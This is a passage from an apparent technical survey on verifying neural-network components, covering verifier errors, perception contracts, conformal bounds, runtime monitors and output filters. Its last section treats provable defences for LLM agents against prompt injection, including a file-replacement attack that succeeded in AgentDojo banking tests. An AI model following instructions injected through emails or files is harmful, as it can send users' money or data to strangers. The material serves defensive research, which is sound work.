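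Szász and colleagues designed these networks to deceive, whereas rounding errors in ordinary networks are usually tiny. A team that trains its own controller could allow for them by verifying a stricter contract, for example with a tolerance of 1.249 instead of 1.25, and separately proving that rounding never changes the output by more than 0.001. The second proof would fail for a manipulated network, because rounding can change its output by as much as the difference between its good and bad behaviour. But the standard tools don't do this proof, so it takes extra work. It matters most for a team that downloads its network from a stranger.

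Szász and colleagues offer no practically sound verifier. They expect that building one would require strong assumptions about the computing environment, because finding the order of additions that gives the worst rounding error is probably intractable in general. If the order, precision and rounding are fixed and known, existing methods for bounding a network's output become practically sound when they follow the same order and rules. A safety-critical product could be designed to run this way, though it would run somewhat more slowly.

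### Stating which arithmetic a proof covers

Until recently, a user could not tell a verifier which arithmetic to consider. Most tools read a query written in a common language, VNN-LIB, and a network stored in the ONNX format. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) lists the defects of the language's first version. It had no formal grammar, so different tools accepted incompatible variants. It allowed only one network, with one input and one output. It had no number types, and it did not define the mathematical meaning of a query, so nobody could prove that a tool answered one correctly.

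Version 2.0 supplies all of these. Apart from an opening line with the version number, we would write the car's query as follows:

```smt2
(declare-network controller
  (declare-input X real [2])
  (declare-output C real [1]))
(assert (>= X[0] 0.09375))
(assert (<= X[0] 0.90625))
(assert (>= X[1] 0.09375))
(assert (<= X[1] 0.90625))
(assert (or
  (<= (+ C[0] (* 16.0 X[0]) (* -8.0 X[1])) 2.75)
  (>= (+ C[0] (* 16.0 X[0]) (* -8.0 X[1])) 5.25)))
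```

The query describes a violation, so the contract holds if the query has no solution. The word `real` explicitly allows the verifier to treat the network as a function on real numbers, and records that the result may be wrong for the deployed version. If the user writes `float32` instead, the query is about 32-bit rounded arithmetic. The sums in the last three lines are then rounded too, but the car's system proof uses exact numbers, so someone still has to account for the difference.

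ONNX has no formal definition of what its operators compute. A working group began writing one for part of the format in 2024 but had announced no release date by 2026. Roy and colleagues work around this with a *network theory*, which lists the information VNN-LIB needs about a model format, such as its number types and the function each model computes. They define VNN-LIB's query language relative to any such theory and have formalised the whole standard in Agda. This makes the language precise, but a query about a real ONNX file has a complete meaning only once somebody writes the theory for that version of ONNX. A theory also assigns each model a single function, so it cannot describe hardware that adds numbers in a different order from one run to the next.

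### Errors in the verifiers themselves

Verifiers can return wrong results, and competitions have had trouble detecting them because their test problems usually come without known solutions. The annual verification competition, VNN-COMP, settles some disagreements between tools by majority vote. It also counts a network as robust if no tool finds a valid counterexample, so an error shared by all the tools would go unnoticed.

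*Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues, 2026) tests five leading verifiers on 225 problems built so that the network is provably robust, meaning that no permitted change to the input alters its classification. Several verifiers wrongly reported counterexamples, mostly because of small numerical tolerances in cases that were only just robust. These errors waste time but are easy to detect by running the network on the reported input.

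The opposite error is dangerous because it certifies an unsafe network. In a separate test with networks that were not robust, Troxell and colleagues found that a popular verifier made this error because of a bug in how it handled output conditions joined by "or". The developers have since fixed the bug. The car's query also joins output conditions with "or", because the output can be wrong in two directions.

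One remedy is to prove the verifier itself correct, as *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) does for a tool that certifies individual classifications. The tool is written in Dafny, a language in which a program's proof accompanies its code. For each pair of classes, it computes a limit L on how fast the difference between their scores can change as the input changes. It certifies an answer against input changes of size up to e if the answer's score exceeds each other class's score by more than e times the L for that pair. For example, if the lead is 3 and L is 4, the tool certifies changes of up to 0.5, which can reduce the lead by at most 2, but not changes of up to 0.8, which could reduce it by 3.2.

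An earlier, unverified tool used the same idea, and Tobler and colleagues found two programming errors and a rounding problem in it. For a network they prepared to trigger one of the errors, the old tool reported that 98.42% of 10,000 test images were correctly classified and robust. Tobler and colleagues found input changes within the certified size that altered the network's answer for 8,682 of the images. Their own certifier calculates with exact fractions, and its proof rules out all three faults. But it handles only ReLU networks with fully connected layers. Its specification describes the network in exact arithmetic, and Tobler and colleagues acknowledge that some floating-point issues remain. The certifier also proves only robustness, so it could not establish the car's contract.

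### Making the network a definition in Lean

TorchLean defines its network in Lean instead of treating it as an opaque function, so the contract can be a theorem about that definition instead of an axiom. An outside program can still do the search and return a certificate, which records the bounds and case splits behind its answer. A checker in Lean then verifies the record step by step. For the two-neuron controller, the certificate could specify a split on whether y − 2x is negative, and each case takes one line of algebra to verify. Even if the outside program has a bug, a sound checker won't accept a false result.

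The checker can accept a result only if its own methods can reproduce it. When George and colleagues tried this approach on digit-recognition problems, carrying simple ranges through the network proved none of them, for the same reason it failed on the two-neuron controller. All the proofs that Lean confirmed came from tracking linear relations. The outside program used a stronger search and solved more problems than Lean confirmed.

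George and colleagues can also interpret the same network definition in several kinds of arithmetic, including exact real numbers, ranges and a bit-by-bit model of 32-bit numbers. They proved that basic operations in the bit-level model give the exact result correctly rounded, provided that no number overflows or becomes undefined. A team can therefore state a theorem about rounded arithmetic inside Lean. The proof does not cover graphics processors. TorchLean declares the operations that run on them with Lean's `opaque` keyword, and where testing is the only evidence that they match their definitions, it records the match as an assumption. Proofs can then examine the network's structure but not how the hardware carries out each operation. These operations are easier to test than a whole network, and many networks share them, but the order of additions on a graphics processor may still vary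 between runs.

### Limits on size and on the kind of property

Verifiers have handled their largest networks in work on robustness, where they check only slight changes to one input, but a contract like the car's covers every permitted input. In 2024, Teuber and colleagues put their limit for such contracts at 270 ReLU neurons, the size of the aircraft networks, and cited other work on properties of the whole input space that had reached 100 neurons. The size of network that can be verified also depends on the number of inputs and the form of the contract. Marabou verified the far larger cross-wind controller, but that network has only two inputs and a linear contract.

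Even robustness is still difficult to prove for fairly simple networks. Troxell and colleagues also ran the five verifiers on two older benchmarks, with six minutes per problem on ordinary processors. The best verifier solved 47 of 90 problems about fully connected digit classifiers, and 20 of 30 about image-recognition networks. Some of the verifiers can use graphics processors, which would probably improve these results.

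The table below shows each verifier's total results on the 225 cases with known answers. The last column covers 35 of those cases, which contain attention, the mechanism language models use to relate words to each other.

| Verifier | Solved, of 225 | Attention cases solved, of 35 |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 193 | 35 |
| NeuralSAT | 188 | 35 |
| PyRAT | 160 | 17 |
| Marabou | 122 | 0 |
| nnenum | 105 | 0 |

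Marabou, which Vehicle uses, and nnenum, which Mosaic uses, could not process the attention networks. The other tools' success doesn't show that they can verify language models, because each case is a small module that Troxell and colleagues built so that its robustness could be proved by hand.

The form of the contract also limits what can be verified. Vehicle accepts linear conditions that must hold for all inputs, but not conditions that combine "for every" with "there is", such as "for every current reading there is a previous reading at which the controller does nothing." Mosaic also accepts polynomial conditions, but only for networks made of linear pieces. VerSAILLE's theory also covers smooth neurons such as sigmoids, but Teuber and colleagues had no working tool for them. A faster verifier would ease the limits on size, but it would not provide a formula for tasks such as pedestrian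 recognition. Daggitt and colleagues say that Vehicle does not easily apply to language processing or computer vision because such formulas are missing.

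## When the contract cannot be proved: measuring, monitoring and enforcing it

When no verifier can prove that a learned component meets its contract, engineers can measure how often it does, check each output while the system runs, or force every output to comply. The system theorem is the same in each case, but it supports a different claim about the deployed system.

### Perception contracts

A good estimate of a plane's position is easy to define in terms of the plane's true position, though nobody can define one in terms of pixels. For example, when the plane is 2 metres left of the centre line, the estimate should be between 1.5 and 2.5 metres. A condition of this kind is called a *perception contract*. *Refining Perception Contracts* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) defines it as a function M that gives, for each true state of the system, the set of estimates the perception software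 may return.

The function has to meet two conditions. *Conformance* means that the software's actual estimate lies in the set in every state and environment covered. *Correctness* means that the system stays safe even if the software returns the most harmful estimate in the set every time. We can prove correctness because it involves only M, the controller and the physics, but Li and colleagues measure conformance because it depends on cameras, light and a neural network. The weakest contract for the taxiway was derived only from the rest of the system, whereas a perception contract is also fitted to the errors of particular software.

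Li and colleagues tested the method on a simulated aircraft landing by camera from 2.3 kilometres away. A network finds known points on the runway in the image, and a geometric calculation turns them into a position and orientation. The aircraft must stay inside a series of boxes that shrink towards the touchdown point. The method is a loop:

1. Sample aircraft states and lighting conditions at random and record the software's estimates.
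2. Fit one curve to the typical estimate for each true state, and another to the spread, wide enough to include a chosen share of the samples.
3. Compute every position the aircraft could reach if all estimates stayed within that spread.
4. If some of these positions lie outside the boxes, divide the starting positions into smaller groups, drop the lighting conditions with the largest errors, and repeat.

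After 12 rounds, all the computed positions lay inside the boxes. The loop had discarded most dim-light conditions and a patch of nearly normal brightness in which sun glare hid the runway points. In 8 of 10 simulations under discarded conditions, the aircraft left the boxes.

The fitted contract covered 92.4% of the samples, against a target of 90%. In 30 new simulated landings it covered 98.6% of some 30,000 estimates, and all 30 aircraft stayed inside the boxes. But the safety proof assumes that the contract covers every estimate. At 98.6% coverage, it misses about 14 of the roughly 1,000 estimates in a typical landing, so the proof doesn't apply to that landing. One of the 30 aircraft did leave the region the analysis computed. The safe landings are evidence independent of the proof, but by our calculation 30 of them are only enough to show, with 95% confidence, that fewer than about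 10% of such landings would fail. The study is more convincing as a way to find dangerous lighting than as a proof that landings are safe.

### What a clean test record supports

Suppose a component passes 10,000 independent random tests without a violation. If its failure rate were p, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. This drops below 5% once p exceeds about 0.0003, so we can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 0.0003.

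Li and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality, which works for any number of violations. It subtracts √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) from the observed success rate, where n is the number of tests and 1 − δ is the confidence. For 10,000 tests without a violation, it would give an upper limit of 1.2% on the violation rate, about forty times as high as the exact calculation. It also assumes that the contract was fixed before the samples were drawn. The landing method fits the contract to the same samples, so a careful team would measure conformance again on new ones.

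For a system that takes 1,000 steps, the earlier bound of N × ε limits the probability of at least one violation to 1,000 × 0.0003 = 0.3. The steps need not be independent, but the inputs at each step must follow the distribution used in the tests. This is a strong condition, because the inputs in a running system depend on the component's earlier outputs. Testing complete runs avoids this condition. If 300 independent runs of 1,000 steps contain no violation, we can say with 95% confidence that at most 1% of runs would contain one.

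None of these figures covers an adversary who chooses the inputs. The car controller capped at 8.4 has a 31% chance of passing 10,000 random tests, yet anyone who can feed it readings of 3.25 and −3.25 can make it fail every time. The figures also don't cover a change in the weather. If the testers took their readings from calm days, they may never have tried such extreme values, which a storm could produce often.

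### Conformal bounds on whole runs

*Conformal prediction* uses recorded errors to bound future errors with a stated probability, without assuming that the errors follow a particular distribution. Jahanshahi and Chen (2026), in *Control Barrier-Value Functions under Partial Observability*, apply it to a simulated vehicle that must avoid obstacles using noisy position measurements. They made 500 calibration runs in which they knew the true state, and recorded the largest estimation error in each. They used the 476th smallest of these errors, 0.0742, as the bound. If the next run is like the calibration runs, its largest error is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 501 errors, so it stays within the bound with probability at least 476/501, or 95%.

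The bound then becomes an assumption of the safety proof. Jahanshahi and Chen enlarge each obstacle by the bound, plus an allowance for errors that grow between measurements, and prove that the vehicle's estimated position stays clear of the enlarged obstacles. The vehicle itself therefore avoids the real obstacles for the whole five-second run with probability at least 95%.

Each run counts as one sample, so we don't need to add up probabilities over steps. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) considers both approaches and describes the bound on a whole run as more efficient. To keep the total risk over 1,000 steps at 5%, we could allow each step a risk of only 0.005%. By our arithmetic, the standard conformal method needs at least 19,999 calibration samples for any finite bound at that level, but only 19 for a 5% risk on whole runs.

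The 95% is an average over runs, and the figure for a particularly difficult starting position may be much lower. It is also an average over possible calibration sets. For a given calibration set of 500 independent runs, the true figure will usually lie between 93% and 97%. *Differentiable Optimization Layered Safety-Critical Control for Risk-Aware Navigation via Conformal Prediction* (2026), which enlarges detected obstacles in a similar way, therefore uses a form of the guarantee that holds for a fixed calibration set.

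The main assumption is that the next run is like the calibration runs. Formally, this is *exchangeability*, which means that reordering the runs would not change their joint probability. New weather can break this assumption, and so can a new controller, because it takes the vehicle into different states. Jahanshahi and Chen calibrated with the controller they would later use, and repeated the calibration until the bound settled. Their estimator was a short formula. A neural network would also need trustworthy limits on how fast its error can grow between measurements. *Pixels to Proofs* (2026) adds a second calibrated set that marks the region covered by the calibration data, but its guarantee still assumes exchangeable errors.

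### A separate contract for each situation

A single error bound must cover the worst conditions, so it is too loose for the others. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) divides the system's states into regions and calculates a bound for each, making the safety analysis less pessimistic. A single average, by contrast, can hide poor performance in rare conditions.

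For a network that detects people in driving images, *CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) divides the operating conditions into situations by weather and light, and gives the network a separate probabilistic guarantee in each.

| Situation | People in the images | People detected | Estimated detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All combined | 24,650 | 16,101 | 65% |
| Clear, daytime | 4,242 | 2,758 | 65% |
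| Rainy, night | 375 | 218 | 58% |
| Foggy, dawn or dusk | 22 | 5 | 25% |

The last estimate is slightly above 5/22 because the method starts with one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, which matter only when data is scarce. A standard 95% interval for 5/22 is about 8% to 45%. Even this interval may be too narrow, since several of the 22 people may appear in the same picture.

Pacti's crosswalk example required a detector to recognise at least 60% of pedestrians at every distance. This detector would pass on the combined figure but fail in fog at dawn or dusk, where a system theorem that relied on the 60% would not apply. With separate contracts, the developers can restrict the car to situations where the evidence is good enough, but the car then needs to recognise its situation reliably. When Herd and colleagues deliberately labelled some clear-day results as fog, even a small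 number visibly raised the estimate for fog.

Moving a system to a new place raises the same problem. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* models the whole system with ranges of probabilities instead of single values. It verifies safety for that model, then validates the model where the system will operate.

### Checking each output and switching to a fallback

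A program can also check the contract every time the component returns an output. For the car, if |c(x, y) + 2x − y| is 1.25 or more, the program replaces the network's output with y − 2x, the formula that showed that the contract is consistent. The network and the check together meet the contract, because every output either passes the check or comes from a formula that meets the contract.

When the physics is more complicated, ModelPlex can derive the check from a safety proof, as it did for the cruise-control contract in VerSAILLE. In our example, a car is closing on the one in front at 10 metres per second with a gap of 22 metres. The monitor would reject an acceleration of 2, and the fallback would brake.

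The monitor has to check an action before it is taken, because switching once the gap has become dangerous would be too late. After one second at the rejected acceleration, the gap would be 11 metres and the braking distance 14.4 metres, so even full braking would not prevent a collision.

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways to intervene. *Switching*, known as the Simplex architecture, hands control to a simpler verified controller. *Shielding* keeps the network in control but rejects or changes individual actions that would take the system out of the safe region. A system can use both, with the shield handling isolated bad actions and the switch handling more serious failures.

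The fallback must be proved safe in every state where it may take over, because a fallback that seems cautious can be dangerous. Suppose the car's fallback returns 0, which leaves the steering alone. The car has been on the centre line for two steps, the network returns a permitted 1.2, and the wind shifts by 1, which takes the car to 2.2 metres. If the monitor rejects the network's next output and the fallback returns 0, the car keeps its sideways motion and reaches 4.4 metres, well off the road. A fallback that uses the same faulty camera as the network may also fail at the same moment. A pilot who receives a bad advisory can't stop the aircraft in mid-air.

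With a proved fallback, the claim about the system is now that at every step either the network's output passed the check or the fallback was in control. This is enough for safety, but it would also be true if the network were useless and failed every check, so that the fallback was always in control.

Checking the contract doesn't test the model's assumptions about the wind and the sensor. ModelPlex can generate monitors for the physical model too, and we can work one out for the car by hand. If the wind and the sensor stay within their assumed limits, the next reading differs from 2x − y + c(x, y) by at most 2. The wind shift contributes up to 1, and the sensor errors in three readings contribute up to 1 more. A larger difference proves that the wind or the sensor has exceeded its limit, but the alarm comes only after the car has moved, and violations that keep the difference within 2 can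 go undetected.

### Contracts that mention the true state

A program can check the car's contract because the contract mentions only the readings and the output. A perception contract compares the estimate with the true state, which the system does not know at run time. Likewise, if the detector is the car's only source of information about pedestrians, no monitor can check the contract "if a pedestrian is on the crosswalk, the detector reports one." A second sensor can expose disagreements, but the monitor then depends on that sensor being right. Zheng and colleagues add that a verified property may be impossible to monitor because it depends on future behaviour or takes too long to check.

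Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, get around this by using the perception contract in reverse, to work out which true states could have produced a given estimate. For example, if the estimated gap to the car in front is 20 metres and the contract allows an error of 5, the true gap is between 15 and 25 metres. The controller then acts as if the riskiest of these states were true, and brakes for a gap of 15 metres.

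They prove that this keeps the system safe under two main conditions. The true state must always be among the candidates, and any action that is safe in a riskier state must also be safe in a less risky one. The second condition can fail in traffic, where braking hard for a car that seems close may cause a collision if the car is actually far ahead and a lorry is right behind.

The method was tested in 54 simulated driving scenarios, which combined three roads, six kinds of weather and three controllers. All 54 were safe with perfect perception. With real perception networks, the nine in clear weather were safe and the 45 in fog and rain were not. The correction made 33 of the 45 (73%) safe and increased journey times in those scenarios by an average of 2.8%.

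A second neural network, trained on about 5,000 recorded examples, produced the sets of candidate states. On test data, the set contained the true state 91.2% of the time, and Miao and colleagues trace all 12 remaining failures to moments when it did not. The correction therefore relies on another learned component whose contract is unproved. The choice of controller also mattered, since nine of the 12 failures occurred with one controller, three with a second and none with the third.

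### Forcing the output into the permitted set

An output filter changes the component's output so that it always meets the contract. For the car, the filter keeps the output within 1.2 of y − 2x:

```lean
def limited (net : ℚ → ℚ → ℚ) (x y : ℚ) : ℚ :=
  max (y - 2*x - 1.2) (min (net x y) (y - 2*x + 1.2))

theorem limited_ok (net : ℚ → ℚ → ℚ) :
    MeetsContract (limited net) := ...

theorem limited_safe (net : ℚ → ℚ → ℚ) :
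    StaysOnRoad (limited net) :=
  safe_of_contract (limited net) (limited_ok net)
```

The filter lowers any network output above the band to the upper limit and raises any output below the band to the lower limit, so the quantity in the contract never exceeds 1.2 in size. The last theorem holds for every function `net`, so nobody needs to run a verifier, and even an untrained network with random weights would keep the car on the road.

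The remaining 0.05 leaves room for rounding. Real networks can also return "not a number", a special value that doesn't exist among Lean's rational numbers. In some programming languages, minimum and maximum can let this value through, so the filter's code has to test for it separately.

The safety argument now rests on the filter, mainly on the formula y − 2x, which would keep the car on the road without any network. The network only chooses a point within a band 2.4 wide. Even in a steady wind with an exact sensor, a bad network could move the car from 1.2 metres on one side of the centre line to 1.2 metres on the other at every step, and the theorem would still hold. Developers still have to test how well the network drives, and they should record how often the filter acts, because constant corrections can hide a broken network.

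A filter also needs a permitted action that the system can carry out. Jahanshahi and Chen's filter picks the permitted control closest to the one requested, but they guarantee that a permitted control exists only when the system is inside a safe region computed in advance. If no permitted control exists, the software can relax the safety condition to get an answer, but the system is then no longer guaranteed to be safe. The car's band always contains a number, but steering that can change the velocity by only 5 per step can't always reach it.

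Finally, the designer must be able to calculate which outputs are permitted. The designer can do this for steering commands, but a filter for a pedestrian detector would itself have to determine whether a pedestrian was there.

### Networks that abstain

Robustness can be enforced on an image classifier without knowing the right answer. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, 2021) adds an extra output to the network that means "no answer". The test for answering resembles the one in Tobler and colleagues' certifier. It uses a limit K on how fast each class's score can change with the input to check that the leading class would stay ahead after the worst permitted change. If the check fails, the network abstains.

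Leino and colleagues prove that whenever the network gives an answer, no input change of the chosen size can alter the underlying classification. During training they count abstaining as a mistake, which encourages the network to keep its limits K small. On handwritten digits, their network gave correct, certified answers for 63% of test images against changes of up to 1.58, better than earlier methods.

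The guarantee holds only if K is large enough. Leino and colleagues calculate K by multiplying one number per layer, and they compute each number with a procedure that approaches the true value from below. If the procedure stops too early, K is too small, and the network may answer when it should abstain.

The surrounding program has to handle cases where the network gives no answer, which again requires a fallback with its own proof. The contract also guarantees only that answers are stable, not that they are correct, so a network that answers "no pedestrian" for every picture satisfies it without ever abstaining.

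## Proofs that hold whatever a language model outputs

The output filter kept the car on the road for every function `net`, even an untrained one. The same approach works for large language models. Nobody can yet prove that one meets a useful contract, but we can use a contract that requires only that the model return some text. Every language model meets this contract, so we have nothing to prove about the model itself. The system theorem then has to cover every possible output, and any safety it establishes comes from the program around the model.

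That program matters most when the model is part of an *agent*, a system in which the model's text can trigger actions such as sending email or moving money. Agents also read text that strangers wrote. In a *prompt injection*, that text contains instructions that the model follows as if they came from the user. A proof that holds for every model output also holds under prompt injection, and it doesn't need a description of how the attack works.

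### An assistant that pays only approved recipients

Suppose an assistant reads its user's email and can make payments, but its payment tool accepts only recipients on a list the user has approved.

```lean
structure Payment where
  payee  : String
  amount : ℕ

def ledger (approved : List String) (parse : String → Option Payment)
    (out : ℕ → String) : ℕ → List Payment
  | 0     => []
  | n + 1 =>
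    match parse (out n) with
    | some p => if p.payee ∈ approved
                then p :: ledger approved parse out n
                else ledger approved parse out n
    | none   => ledger approved parse out n

theorem only_approved (approved : List String)
    (parse : String → Option Payment) (out : ℕ → String) (n : ℕ) :
    ∀ p ∈ ledger approved parse out n, p.payee ∈ approved := ...
```

Here `out` is the sequence of texts the model returns, `parse` extracts the payment request, if any, from a text, and `ledger` lists the payments made so far.

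The proof is by induction on the number of steps. Before the first step, the ledger is empty. Suppose that every payment in the first n steps went to an approved recipient. If the next text contains no request, or contains a request to pay somebody who isn't on the list, the ledger stays the same. If it contains a request to pay an approved recipient, the ledger gains one payment to that recipient. In either case, every payment in the first n + 1 steps went to an approved recipient.

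Because `out` can be any sequence of texts, the model's replies may depend on a malicious email, on chance or on everything that has happened before, and the same input can produce different outputs. The theorem also holds for every parser, so badly formed text can't invalidate it.

To apply the theorem to a real assistant, we have to assume four things that Lean has not checked:

- Every payment goes through this code. If the assistant can also run other programs that have access to the bank account, money can leave by that route.
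- The bank pays the recipient that the code checked. If the list contains names but the bank goes by account numbers, the check and the payment may concern different people.
- Nothing the model does can change the list.
- The user approved the right people.

The first of these is known in computer security as *complete mediation*, which means that no action can bypass the check. None of the four is about the model, so changing the model doesn't require a new proof.

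The theorem doesn't limit amounts, so the assistant could pay the landlord ten times. We could add a budget by keeping a running total of payments and refusing any payment that would push the total over the budget. The same kind of induction would prove that the total stays within the budget.

### Scope, budgets and event records

David, Guarnieri and Gervais (2026), in *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems*, prove a general version of this theorem in Lean. Their "contract" is a set of rules for the system's actions, so it corresponds to the system property here, not to a contract on the model. Their monitor allows an action only if its target is in scope, its type is allowed and not explicitly forbidden, the running costs stay within budget, and any declared disclosure goes to an authorised destination. The theorem guarantees that, for every finite sequence of proposed actions,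 the actions the monitor allows satisfy the rules.

Their example is an agent that looks for weaknesses in a client's websites with the client's permission. It may send at most 10,000 requests, only to subdomains of one domain, and only GET and HEAD requests, which retrieve a page or its headers. If a page redirects the agent to another company's domain, the monitor blocks the request to that domain, regardless of what led the model to make it.

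The proof is a few lines long, but establishing its main premise takes much more work. Every real action must appear as a correct event record, the monitor must receive the record in time to stop the action, and the record must list every disclosure the rules are meant to cover. A monitor in the operating system, for example, can detect that the agent is opening a connection, but encryption hides whether the request is a GET or a POST. To enforce the client's rule, the monitor has to read the request before it is encrypted. David and colleagues leave these obligations to whoever deploys the system.

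### Labels that follow the data

A list of approved recipients can't stop a stranger's email from influencing which of them gets paid, or private data from leaking in a payment reference. To prevent this, the program has to track where its data came from. *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) presents LLMbda, a small programming language for agents that tracks this automatically. A program in LLMbda can send the model a message, receive a reply, and clear the conversation or make a temporary copy of it. The reply may be code, which the program then runs.

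In the basic examples, a value can be labeled "untrusted", "secret", or both. Anything computed from several values gets all their labels, so adding an untrusted amount to a secret balance gives a result that is both. Conversations have labels too. Once the program has sent an untrusted email to the model, every later reply in that conversation is untrusted, and so is everything computed by code in those replies. A program can keep the untrusted label off its main conversation by having the model read the email in a separate copy of the conversation. Tools can check labels before acting. For example, a payment tool can refuse an untrusted recipient.

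Labels also have to cover the program's choices. If a program sends a message only when a secret is true, anyone who sees whether the message arrives learns the secret. LLMbda therefore tracks the labels of the conditions that led to the current point in the program, and stops the run if a secret condition is about to change a public conversation.

### The noninterference theorem

*Noninterference* means that data an observer isn't allowed to see doesn't affect what the observer sees. A language model samples its replies, so noninterference has to be stated in terms of probabilities. Some runs also produce no result, because they never finish or a label check stops them.

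Take two starting states that differ only in secret data. Garby and colleagues prove that the two distributions of publicly visible results are *compatible*. This means that we can assign each result a number at least as large as its probability in both distributions, with the numbers adding up to at most 1. Here is an example of our own:

| | Result "yes" | Result "no" | No result |
|---|---|---|---|
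| Secret is 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Secret is 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Larger value | 0.6 | 0.4 | |

The larger values add up to 1, so these distributions are compatible, and the difference between them could come entirely from which runs stop early. If the first row were 0.7 and 0.2, the larger values would add up to 1.1, and the theorem rules out any such program. When every run finishes, compatible distributions must be identical. Otherwise, they can differ by at most the average probability of no result, which is 10% in the table.

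The theorem holds for every program in the language, including agents that run code the model writes during a run. The proof uses a second way of running a program, which skips any computation as soon as its label is one the observer may not see and substitutes a dummy value. This version never uses the data that differ between the two starting states, so it gives the same distribution for both. It is also at least as likely as the real program to produce each visible result. Its distribution therefore has the numbers that the definition of compatibility requires.

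The same theorem covers trust. If two starting states differ only in untrusted data, the results labelled as trusted must be compatible. Useful agents sometimes need an exception, so LLMbda has an `endorse` command that relabels untrusted data as trusted. For example, a model in a separate conversation might sort an email into one of eight categories, and the program might endorse the category. The email's author can influence the choice of category, which carries at most three bits of information, but can't insert their own words. A second theorem shows that endorsing data never weakens the protection of secrets.

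### How a live model enters the proof

The program that runs LLMbda agents is written in Lean, and the theorems are about that program. One of its arguments is an *oracle*, a function that returns a reply for each call number and conversation. The call number works like the seeds described earlier, so the same conversation can get a different reply on a later call. For a live model, the oracle is an opaque Lean constant whose hidden implementation sends a request over the internet. In the proofs, it is one of all the possible oracles.

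Garby and colleagues also prove that if the oracle's replies are drawn at random with the model's probabilities, the program's results have exactly the distribution that the noninterference theorem describes. They allow the replies to contain anything but assume that each reply depends only on the conversation sent and on chance. In our reading, a provider's service that remembered earlier conversations would break this assumption, because an email read in a separate conversation could then influence the main one.

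### The banking tests

Garby and colleagues tested whether such an agent is still useful by writing one in LLMbda and running it on the banking part of AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection. The agent writes its plan as code before it reads any outside data, and tries the plan in a simulated world before running it for real. They compared it with CaMeL, an earlier system that also tracks labels but has no comparable proof. The table shows how many of 48 runs completed the user's task without an attack.

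| System | GPT-5.2 | Qwen3.7-plus | MiMo-v2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMbda agent | 36 | 36 | 31 |
| LLMbda agent without `endorse` | – | 30 | 26 |
| CaMeL, policy checks off | 32 | – | 34 |
| CaMeL, policy checks on | 18 | – | 18 |

The 1,296 attacked runs covered every combination of 16 tasks, nine attacks and three models, with three repetitions of each. Two attacks succeeded, both with GPT-5.2 and both on the same task. The user had asked the agent to read a file and make the payment described in it, but the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request.

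These two successes don't contradict the theorems. The agent's plan endorsed the file's contents, and once a program endorses data, the remaining guarantee covers only secrets. Without `endorse`, the system blocks the attack but also blocks the legitimate version of the task, because a label can record that the payment details came from a file but not whether the bill is genuine.

The low number of successful attacks is weak evidence that the label checks work. In 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attack needs a tool or file that the agent's plan would never use, so it would generally fail even without label checks. In the other 47, CaMeL with its checks off still resisted all 141 attacks with GPT-5.2 and 138 of 141 with MiMo-v2.5. The benchmark therefore hardly distinguishes systems that enforce labels from systems that don't, and the case for LLMbda's security depends on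 the theorems. The tests do show that an agent can remain useful with label checks, although with so few tasks the completion rates are uncertain by about 20 percentage points either way. The bank was also simulated inside LLMbda, and Garby and colleagues list the lack of a model of real external tools as a limitation.

### Comparing an agent with one that never obeys strangers

Noninterference rules out some useful agents, such as a calendar assistant that deliberately reveals private data by telling anyone who requests a meeting when its user is free. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) therefore compares an agent with a *reference agent*, which follows the same plan under the same monitor but whose model never obeys instructions in untrusted text. The real agent is *relatively secure* if, whenever an attacker can use it to distinguish two possible values of the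 user's data, the attacker could also distinguish them using the reference agent, perhaps by sending a different message.

The main theorem, proved in Isabelle, is that every plan is relatively secure if, as soon as the agent first reads untrusted text, a monitor permanently revokes every tool that an injected instruction could call. For example, an assistant that summarises email can no longer fetch web pages once it opens the first message, so it can't send the user's account number to a stranger's website.

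Unlike Garby and colleagues, Dongol restricts how the model behaves. Each injected instruction may lead to only one tool call, and the model must obey on a schedule fixed in advance. The content of the call may depend on the user's secrets, but whether the model obeys at a given moment may not. Dongol leaves to future work the case where obeying depends on a secret or on the monitor's response. This restriction is a contract in the usual sense, and nobody has proved that a real language model meets it. A real model may process private data and a stranger's instructions together, so the data could well affect whether it obeys.

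The definition still counts an agent as relatively secure if a stranger's email that isn't a meeting request causes the assistant to send the calendar, because a genuine request would have revealed the same information. A monitor that refuses every call is also secure, so someone has to test separately that the agent can still do its job.

Dongol gives an example of a more serious weakness, which we restate with a four-digit PIN. Suppose the plan lets a stranger guess the PIN once and tells them whether they were right, but an injection makes the agent send them the PIN. The agent still counts as relatively secure, because the plan already lets a stranger tell any two PINs apart by guessing one of them, even though a single guess among 10,000 possibilities normally reveals very little. Dongol also gives a stricter definition that rejects this agent. The theorem about withdrawing tools doesn't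 depend on the looser definition, because the theorem's proof matches every run with a reference run in which the attacker does and sees exactly the same things.

Dongol lists seven conditions a deployment must meet, including complete mediation. A refused request must have no effect an attacker can see. Displaying a reply to the user must not load an image from an attacker's server. A calendar that accepts invitations from outsiders can't count as a trusted source.

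### Approvals and proofs for each call

When an agent keeps notes between sessions, text that a stranger plants today may affect what the agent does next month. In *PerMIT*, Jiang, Bai and colleagues (2026) hide untrusted notes from the main model until somebody approves the exact text at a gate. They prove two theorems that hold for every strategy the agent might follow, and they checked the single-user core in Lean. The first theorem shows that every value reaching a sensitive tool was either typed by the user or approved at the gate for that tool. The second compares two runs with the same user inputs and random choices but different untrusted notes. If the gate displays the same things and receives the same decisions in both runs, the agent also does the same things.

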